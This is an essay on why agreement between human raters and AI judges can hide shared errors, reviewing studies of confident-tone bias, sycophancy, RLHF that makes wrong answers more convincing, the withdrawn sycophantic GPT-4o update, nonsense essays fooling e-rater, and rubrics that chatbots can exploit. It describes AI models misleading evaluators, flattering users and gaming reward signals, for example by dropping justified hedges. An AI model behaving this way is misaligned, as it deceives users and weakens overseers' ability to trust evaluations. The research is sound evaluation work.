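When every rater makes the same mistake, an agreement filter can't remove it, and no other calculation on their labels can detect it. If five raters are unanimous on 90 pairs of answers, an analyst will compute the same statistics from their votes whether they were right about all 90 or all chose the worse answer on 20.

Errors are easier to find when raters disagree. If one answer in a pair is better and two raters choose differently, one of them must be wrong. Statisticians can estimate raters' accuracy from votes alone, but their methods typically assume that raters err independently and are right more often than not. Neither assumption holds in deceptive cases, where most raters make the same mistake.

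Comparing ratings with an outside standard, such as a set of known answers, shows when raters agree on the wrong answer only if researchers report more than the average error. Suppose each of five raters is wrong on 30% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 16% of pairs and all five are wrong on 0.2%. If they all make the same errors, all five are wrong on 30%. Most reports of experiments on misled raters don't include enough detail to tell which case is closer to the truth.

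Asking raters an extra question can sometimes expose a shared error. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer. They then picked the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say it is, but people predict on average that 75% will. The method picks "no", because 35% chose it and only 25% were expected to. This happens because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong. According to MIT, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority votes on questions that included state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. But it works only if some people know the answer. If all five raters choose the warm answer about the syrup, that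 answer can't be less popular than they predicted, so the method wouldn't reject it.

### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers checked the answers for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

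| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 answers per style, so the true error rates are uncertain, though the gap is still very large.

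Hosking and colleagues don't report how many workers missed each error, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, four workers checked each answer and the researchers took the majority verdict, counting a tie as half an error. If they did the same here, two or more of the four workers flagged an error in at most 4.4% of the assertive answers. So at least three of the four missed the error in roughly four-fifths or more of the answers that had one. In those cases most workers agreed on the wrong verdict, although one of the four may sometimes have caught the error.

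Nobody would have spotted the problem from the agreement score. In the earlier experiment, agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, and the researchers called this good. The score would also have been 0.64 if each worker had flagged 16% of answers at random.

Some of the workers' mistakes look like a halo effect. When the researchers showed an answer next to the wrong question, workers were more likely to call it factually incorrect, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

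### Flattery and correction

Raters may also prefer answers that tell users what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. A language model wrote two answers to each, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for misconceptions that an AI model rated as more believable.

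This is mainly evidence that people err on average. The researchers plotted majority votes as well as individual choices, but didn't report how often all five workers preferred the false answer. They suggest that combining more people's preferences could reduce sycophancy, but that would work only if many of the errors weren't shared. They also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. One of the hardest, that an average woman who struggled with her weight founded Weight Watchers, is close to the usual account.

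Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers. Each pair has only one label, so the data can't show whether raters agreed.

More recent work suggests the preference for validation is weak and often reasonable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge to grade how much answers validated users in three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more validating one 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruits people in five countries to study diverse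 values.

Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right. The worrying cases are those where the user was wrong, and the datasets differ on them. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred less validation. The datasets had different raters, instructions and conversations, so we can't tell which of these mattered. But raters don't seem to favour unwarranted agreement in every dataset, and a developer may be able to reduce it by collecting labels differently.

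### Wrong answers that pass inspection

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of shared error. The researchers studied whether training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, which they could consult. In another, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

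The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading task, the researchers reported how often people were wrong, but not whether they were wrong about the same answers.

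In the programming results, two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63, but one person's verdict correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If the truth were the only thing their verdicts had in common, two people would correlate at 0.49² = 0.24, so the rest must come from something else they shared. These figures imply that their errors correlate at about 0.51. By the formula for correlated experts, ten such people are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

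What they shared was probably a way of checking. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The official tests averaged 34 per problem. A program could therefore satisfy several people for the same bad reason. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. (A program that failed a single official test also counted as wrong, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable judgments that a program was nearly right.)

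The claim that ordinary training causes this is less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that study's code and found that it cut the reading texts so short that about 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward model was given none of the text, so it couldn't recognise the right answer. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer either, so it could learn little except how to sound right.

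When Chandna and colleagues restored the texts and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The newer model may explain some of the change, because when they cut the texts again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training. Wen and colleagues had told Chandna's team that the information had been left out deliberately, since real raters can't check long documents either.

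Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the two reading set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their results are a strong reason not to treat the 24-point increases on the reading task as typical of RLHF. But they don't account for the raters' errors, since people with the full text accepted more than 40% of wrong answers even before training. The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about 30% of problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, harder-to-read code.

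### What training does with a shared mistake

A rater can only judge the answers a chatbot currently gives, and training changes those answers. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 20% are plainly wrong. Raters approve of 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones, and 90% of the convincing wrong ones, which sound more certain than the correct ones. Each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate.

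| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Plainly wrong | Approval | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 78% | 70% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 0.4% | 81% | 70% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 83% | 72% |
| 20 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 86% | 76% |

The first few rounds help by removing nearly all the plainly wrong answers. After that, convincing wrong answers replace correct ones. By the tenth round, the chatbot is less accurate than at the start, but approval and agreement are both higher.

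These numbers are invented, and real developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. The result also depends on raters preferring convincing errors to correct answers. If they approved of correct answers even slightly more often, further training would keep making the chatbot more accurate. That may be why accuracy rose once Chandna and colleagues restored the texts. Filtering by agreement could leave training data that favors convincing errors, because most of the deceptive pairs it kept in the 1,000-pair example had the wrong label.

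Experiments on sycophancy give mixed results. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one less likely to repeat a user's mistake or give the answer the user suggested. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training probably contributed.

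In a harder test, the researchers told a model to mislead users, sampled 4,096 of its answers to each misconception, and had the reward model choose one. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred the truth would have chosen one only when none of the answers was truthful, which was about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

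Developers can also introduce a preference for agreement through the criteria they give AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

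### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing.

Results on OpenAI's prepared test sets were generally positive, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague complaints against the good results and released the update.

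OpenAI's measurements did not detect sycophancy because none was designed to. The company had researchers working on related issues, but its pre-release checks included no test for it. Its user trials recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use. A user who enjoys flattery may give a thumbs-up, but the rating doesn't show whether the praise was deserved.

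The training had a similar weakness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked useful separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of this shows that agreement between raters caused the failure. OpenAI reports no agreement figures, and none can be calculated from thumbs-up ratings when each user rates their own conversation. The failure resembles a case of misleading agreement because several favourable measures missed the same problem, while the people who noticed something couldn't say exactly what it was. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns of this kind block a release even when the metrics are good.

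### Time, tools and expertise

If raters share errors because they all take the same shortcuts, better working conditions should help. Hosking and colleagues' results fit this, since the researchers checked assertive answers carefully and found about eleven times as many errors as the crowdworkers did. But the researchers had more expertise and motivation as well as more time.

Access to tools isn't enough. Those crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run the code, but this helped only if they thought of an input that would break it. If they had been able to run the 34 official tests, they could have caught every program the researchers counted as wrong.

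Hiring experts is a less certain remedy. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, or about 265 pairs. If one response in each of those pairs is better, either the crowdworkers or the experts agreed on the wrong one.

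We can't assume the experts were right, because they disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all the pairs in the dataset. The 265 pairs also don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards, because two people can easily agree by chance. If all four raters were equally good and each independently chose the better answer 82% of the time, the two groups would still choose opposite answers on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous.

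In *Averaging Bias* (2026), five AI judges checked summary sentences that people had labelled faithful to the source. All five flagged an unsupported claim in 13.9% of these sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A manual check of ten flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed four errors in the first and five in the second, including wrong numbers and missing qualifications. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that AI judges can find real errors in labels that people have accepted. More than half of the sampled warnings were false alarms, so someone still has to check the source.

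AI systems share errors too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers randomly paired answers from different questions. The researchers therefore use unanimous objections from models to decide which labels people should review first, and the reviewers make the final decision.

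There appears to be no controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gives some raters more time, tools or AI help and then counts the errors they still share. Such an experiment couldn't use agreement to measure success, because a remedy that partly works may lower it. If each of the five syrup raters had a 30% chance of redoing the sum, the chance that any two of them agree would fall from 100% to 58%, but there would be an 83% chance that at least one would choose the correct dose. The pair of responses would then show up as disputed, and someone might look at it again, unless the developer filters out disputed pairs.

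## What does agreement show about AI judges?

Developers usually adopt an AI judge because its scores agree with people's. They have a language model score answers that people have already scored, and if the model matches people about as often as two people match each other, they use it in place of human raters. Testing companies took the same steps to automate essay scoring decades earlier, so we know quite a lot about what this kind of evidence can miss.

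### Counting words

Ellis Page introduced computer scoring of essays in 1966. Computers couldn't measure apt word choice directly, so Page proposed measuring something correlated with it, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. ETS's scoring program, e-rater, works similarly. It measures about a dozen features, including grammatical errors, word length and sentence variety, and combines them in a formula fitted to human scores.

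*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual tests for an automated scoring program. Its scores should reach a weighted kappa or correlation of at least 0.70 with human scores. Its agreement with human raters should be less than 0.10 below their agreement with each other, and its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. The threshold is 0.70 because, at that correlation, the program accounts for about half the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Agreement is still a standard measure, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists exact agreement and weighted kappa among its metrics.

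A program that only counted words might pass the correlation test. Les Perelman of MIT, a well-known critic of machine scoring, gathered data on essay length in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. When students had 25 minutes to write, length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in human scores, a correlation of 0.63 to 0.77. Perelman quotes two ETS researchers, Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein, who wrote in 2006 that a scorer using only length could agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, but that such a system is clearly "not valid."

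Length accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores on one-hour essays, but 10% or less when students had 72 hours. Perelman therefore blames the short timed essay as much as the machines. Students who write well under pressure also tend to write more, so part of the effect has an innocent explanation. Length may be fair evidence of ability when students don't know how the program works, but it becomes much worse evidence once they learn that it counts.

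### Which human score?

In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine companies' scoring programs with human readers on eight sets of writing from state tests, about 22,000 pieces in all. A press release announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy". In his *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2013, reprinted 2024), Perelman objected that the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure. Four of the eight sets were short answers that readers had scored for content.

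He also objected that the study measured the human readers' agreement with each other, but measured each program's agreement with a final score. In four sets, that final score was the higher of the two readers' scores. Suppose an essay deserves 3.4, and each reader is equally likely to give it a 3 or a 4. The readers match half the time. A program that always gives a 4 matches the higher score three-quarters of the time, because the final score is 3 only when both readers choose 3.

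The effect could be large. In one of these sets, the two readers gave the same score 59% of the time, while the median program matched the final score 68% of the time. Only one set had an independent score that could be compared with both a human reader's scores and the programs' scores. In that set, the reader matched the independent score on 76% of essays for ideas and organisation, and the best program matched it on 70%. This is too little evidence to show that people are better in general, but it doesn't support the press release either.

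Casabianca and colleagues recommend a stricter comparison. They estimate the average score an essay would get from many human raters, then measure how much better the program predicts it than simply guessing the overall average for every essay. One test question had a weighted kappa of 0.86, well above the usual threshold, but the program's squared error was only 25% lower than that of the simple guess. On another question, which asked students to describe a picture, the reduction was nearly 99%. However, this measure still uses the raters' average as its target, so a program that matched that average perfectly, including the raters' fondness for length, would get a perfect result.

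### Nonsense that scored a six

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its sentences reads "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" They designed the program around e-rater's published features.

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 of these essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just below the site's limit.

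ETS researchers largely confirmed the weakness in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated over 100,000 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version, which added a measure of coherence, gave many of them lower scores, though still "much higher than deserved". The nonsense essays used so many rare words that their vocabulary measurements didn't overlap with those of real essays at all, but e-rater's formula adds up features, so it counted the rare words as more good vocabulary.

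High agreement on students' essays couldn't have revealed this, because no student had written anything like a BABEL essay. Rare words went with good writing in students' essays, but the formula also applied that relationship to essays where it no longer held.

Cahill and colleagues replied that high-stakes exams have safeguards the practice site lacked. If e-rater's score is far from a human rater's, another person reads the essay and the examiners typically discard the machine's score. They also presented a detector for nonsense essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held back for testing, about half of them nonsense. When the researchers ran it on 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had given nearly all of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

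Perelman answered that the detector solves a problem nobody has, since students can't use BABEL in an exam room. But they can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and the detector probably wouldn't catch that. Some evidence supports him. ETS researchers reported in 2012 that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China higher than human raters did, by more than half a point on one task. They suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, because a long, well-formed passage that a student has memorised could get a higher score from the program than from a person who notices that it is off topic.

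But milder tricks don't always work. In another ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of scores stayed the same. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. This also means, though, that we can learn little from his 38 essays about how much an ordinary student could gain by learning a few impressive words.

Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, cites research showing that people tend to undervalue essays in non-standard English even when the answers are just as good, and suggests that a well-designed program might avoid some of that bias. She also quotes ETS researchers acknowledging that automated scoring programs don't explicitly evaluate reasoning, evidence or accuracy. A program trained to match human scores can miss all three and also inherit the raters' bias.

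### Judges that look alike until the answers are right or wrong

A language model can follow an argument, so BABEL essays shouldn't fool it. But developers still validate AI judges largely by their agreement with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested how well that works, using 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. One set of comparisons came from MT-Bench, where human experts had chosen between answers, and another came from JudgeBench, where labels mark which answer is objectively correct.

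| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Raw agreement, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 |

On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B differ by less than a point in raw agreement with human preferences. On JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%, Opus picked the correct answer 95.6% of the time and Llama 66.4%. A developer who validated judges only against human preferences would have almost no reason to choose one over the other. It is also encouraging that the stronger judges were right on most of the items that were hard for the older ones.

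On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one in three because a verdict can be the first answer, the second or a tie. Chance agreement at that rate can't explain most of the gap. Gemini's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, but its actual kappa was 0.511.

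Ties probably account for much of the rest of the gap. The raw figure, which is the one usually reported, leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges matched people well when people had a clear preference and much less well when they didn't. In RewardBench, a third dataset, every pair has a winner, and the gap nearly disappears. Correcting Gemini's raw agreement of 95.6% for chance would give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

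A judge can also match people better than they match each other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.620 with human labels on 200 technical answers, while people reached 0.562 with one another. This can happen if the judge tracks people's average opinion while each person's ratings vary around it. The judge isn't necessarily more accurate than people, because the average may be wrong.

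### Giving the same answer twice

Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges gave the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs again. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency, the highest of the 16 judges tested this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. But the order of the answers noticeably affected both judges' choices. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so the first answer should have won half the time. Its win rate was 19 points away from half with Qwen and 12.5 points away with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

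A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent with itself. A language model's consistency also depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Norman and colleagues, who used temperature 0, cite earlier findings that judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at that setting, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes a judge repeat its verdicts more often, but it doesn't make the first verdict any better.

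Most of the 21 judges had less position bias than these two, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost none (0.4 points). Developers can also reduce the bias by showing each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts. So position bias is manageable, but a repeat test wouldn't reveal it.

### Does the judge notice what changed?

Swapping the order of two answers tests whether a verdict stays the same when it should. A good judge must also change its verdict when the quality it is judging changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure both:

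S (invariance) = the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the construct alone

R (sensitivity) = the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that changes the construct

Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the judge is meant to measure. Making a sentence more formal shouldn't affect a judgment of its accuracy, but it should affect a judgment of its tone. Replacing "some" with "all" can change a claim more than rewriting a whole paragraph, so the size of an edit doesn't show whether it is harmless.

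S and R are logically independent. No edit is both harmless and meaningful, so how often a judge keeps its verdict after harmless edits places no limit on how often it changes its verdict after meaningful ones. A judge that approves everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging the two measures would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report S and R separately.

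The proof shows only what is possible. A real judge that changes its verdict more readily will catch more meaningful edits but also react to more harmless ones, so the two measures are linked. To compare judges fairly, the researchers asked each for a graded score, applied their own cut-off, and compared sensitivity at settings where S was at least 0.90.

They chose a construct that allows small, clear edits: whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. Saying that it may do so in all basins widens the claim's scope. Saying that it substantially and consistently improves forecasts in that one basin increases the claim's strength. Seven judges assessed claims from four fields before and after edits like these, with the following results:

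| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |
| Change the level of formality | No | 5.3% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
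| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

Overall, the judges rarely changed their verdict after harmless edits (S = 0.945), but they also kept it after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319). They did distinguish between the two kinds of edit, since meaningful edits changed verdicts nearly six times as often as harmless ones. Some judges may also have raised or lowered their graded score without crossing the cut-off, which would count as no change.

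All seven judges were less sensitive to strength than to scope, by 12 percentage points on average. They did worst on missing hedges and added intensifiers, the edits that make an answer sound more certain. The crowdworkers similarly found the fewest factual errors in the most assertive answers. A developer who replaced those workers with AI judges might get more consistent ratings with a similar weakness.

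### A test that relies on agreement

Chen and colleagues used human agreement to decide which edits really changed a claim. One family of language models wrote the edits, another screened them, and a third supplied the judges. Three people then read all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and said whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept a type of edit only if the readers agreed on at least 75% of its pairs, and kept a pair only if the majority gave the intended answer.

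This is a reasonable use of agreement, because the readers were answering a narrow question about two sentences they could see. They agreed about 90% of the time on both scope and strength, so the edits the judges failed on weren't ones that also confused people. But the 75% rule removed two important types of harmless edit: those that padded a sentence with extra words, where readers agreed on only 69%, and those that explained a term more fully, where they agreed on only 40%.

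Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim. But even after the researchers removed such phrases in a new batch, one reader thought that 32 of 46 edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. That reader had agreed with the others 88% of the time on the main set, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference. The three seem to have disagreed about whether naming something more precisely makes a claim stronger.

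The S of 0.945 therefore comes from only 96 edits to formatting, formality and word order. It doesn't reflect how judges respond to added length, one of the things most likely to mislead them, because the agreement rule excluded that contested case.

### When the labels can be guessed from the layout

Chen and colleagues also looked at the labels that developers use to validate judges. They built simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers. Across five public sets of preference pairs, these predictors matched 55–67% of the labels, compared with about 50% for guessing. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

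If a developer builds a test set by labeling every answer from a stronger model as better, and that model also writes longer answers, a judge can score well by preferring length. Attempts to fix this can create the opposite bias. In RewardBench, a length control kept preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

A judge that scores 67% on MT-Bench may have learned nothing beyond layout, so the first 17 points above chance are weak evidence that it can assess content. The shortcut helps less at the low end of these results, where 55% is only 5 points above chance. The results also don't show that the labels are wrong, since thorough answers are often longer.

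Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts on the same benchmark, with correlations below 0.011 for every judge. Because the judges matched at least 79% of the votes that had a winner, this is hard to reconcile with the surface predictors' success, though features other than length may explain that success. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found more bias when it added harmless padding to answers, with scores from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model down to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Whether judges show a length bias seems to depend a lot on how researchers test for it.

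### A perfect scorer with a reliability of 0.52

Researchers have started to apply reliability formulas from educational testing to AI judges. These formulas are attractive because they need no correct answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows that the formulas can mostly measure something other than the judge.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts it might contain. Because he chose which facts to include, he knew the right verdict on every line. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers and gave usable verdicts on 180 of them. It was wrong on 4.72% of checklist lines.

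Zhu calculated KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, and got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the correct ones. Even a perfectly accurate judge would have scored almost the same, so someone who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that the judge was unreliable.

The reason is that KR-20 depends on how strongly the checklist lines correlate with one another. If an answer that contains one fact usually contains the others, the coefficient is high. Zhu had included facts more or less at random, so the average correlation between lines was only 0.098. For ten lines, the standard formula gives:

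(10 × 0.098) / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52

In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in overall quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with twice the error rate could get nearly the same KR-20 if the answers differed more.

Correlated errors can raise the coefficient. If Haiku's mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. It was 0.52 because the mistakes clustered within particular questions and answers, which made the lines look more consistent. Human raters who share a blind spot create the same problem, but here the correlated errors come from a single judge.

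The other two formulas also rated a perfect scorer as less than perfect. One of them, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates whether a pass or fail would match the result from a much larger pool of checklist lines. With a pass mark of five facts, it was 0.78 for the perfect scorer and 0.81 for the judge. This estimate may help someone decide whether ten lines are enough, but it can't show whether the judge applied those ten correctly.

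Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present but only 0.1% of the present facts as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could, for example, rewrite those five lines. Zhu tested only one judge, on artificial answers, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the point about the formulas doesn't depend on them.

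### More judges with the same errors

Developers often combine several votes to make a judge more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this on LLMBar, a set of adversarial comparisons. A small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions based on independent votes were typically off by about 8 percentage points, while those that included shared errors were off by less than 1.

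Errors in repeated votes from the larger MiniMax models were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but five such votes are still worth only about 1.3 or 1.4 independent ones. Mixing models helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, perhaps partly because they all worked from the same prompt.

Letting judges debate produced much bigger changes. When the same small Qwen3 model debated a stronger judge, their final verdicts were about 30 points more accurate than those from the first round. Reaching agreement might have improved accuracy here because the weaker judge gave way to the better one. However, some of the gain may have come from fixing unreadable verdicts. The software recorded any first-round verdict it couldn't read as a vote for the first answer, and the researchers hadn't saved enough information to tell how often that happened.

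### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also use AI judges with rubrics to train chatbots. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria and assigns points to each. A judge checks the chatbot's answer against the list, and the points it earns become the reward that training tries to increase. This lets developers train chatbots on tasks that have no single correct answer.

Finer criteria can improve both agreement and validity if they contain the right information. For the syrup question, judges would probably agree on whether an answer "gives a clear dose in millilitres", but the warm answer with the doubled dose would pass. If the criterion's writer worked out the correct dose and changed the criterion to "gives the dose as 7.5 millilitres", judges would probably still agree, and the warm answer would fail.

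Rewording a criterion can help judges read it the same way, but it can't supply a fact that the rubric's author left out. The available evidence fits this. Haiku was right on 95% of lines in Zhu's checklists, where each line stated one checkable fact. In RubricBench, a model judged far more accurately with rubrics written by people than with generated ones. When Han and Kim reworded disputed criteria, agreement with experts did not detectably improve.

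A chatbot can also exploit a rubric that has high inter-rater agreement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Roy and others that tested rubrics for reliability, fit with human preferences and resistance to manipulation. No source of rubrics did well on all three, and some rubrics with high agreement were still exploitable. The rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives a mild example of what can go wrong, since rewarding values such as empathy slightly increased inappropriate agreement with users.

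A low error rate gives less protection during training than in ordinary scoring. Suppose an answer omits a required fact, and the judge has a 10.4% chance of wrongly accepting it, as Haiku did. If the chatbot writes 20 versions of that answer and the judge's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes. Training then makes such answers more common. If the errors instead cluster on a few criteria, they are even easier to exploit during training, because the same omission will keep earning the reward.

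The missed hedges in Chen and colleagues' experiment show how this could make a chatbot overconfident. Suppose a rubric adds one point for sounding direct and subtracts three for overstating the evidence. Deleting a justified "may" earns the extra point every time. If the judge detects the overstatement only 21% of the time, the average penalty is 0.63 points, so deleting the word still raises the average score. The penalty would have to be nearly five points before keeping the word scored better, and a developer couldn't calculate that from the judges' agreement rate.

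## How can feedback be checked without making agreement the goal?

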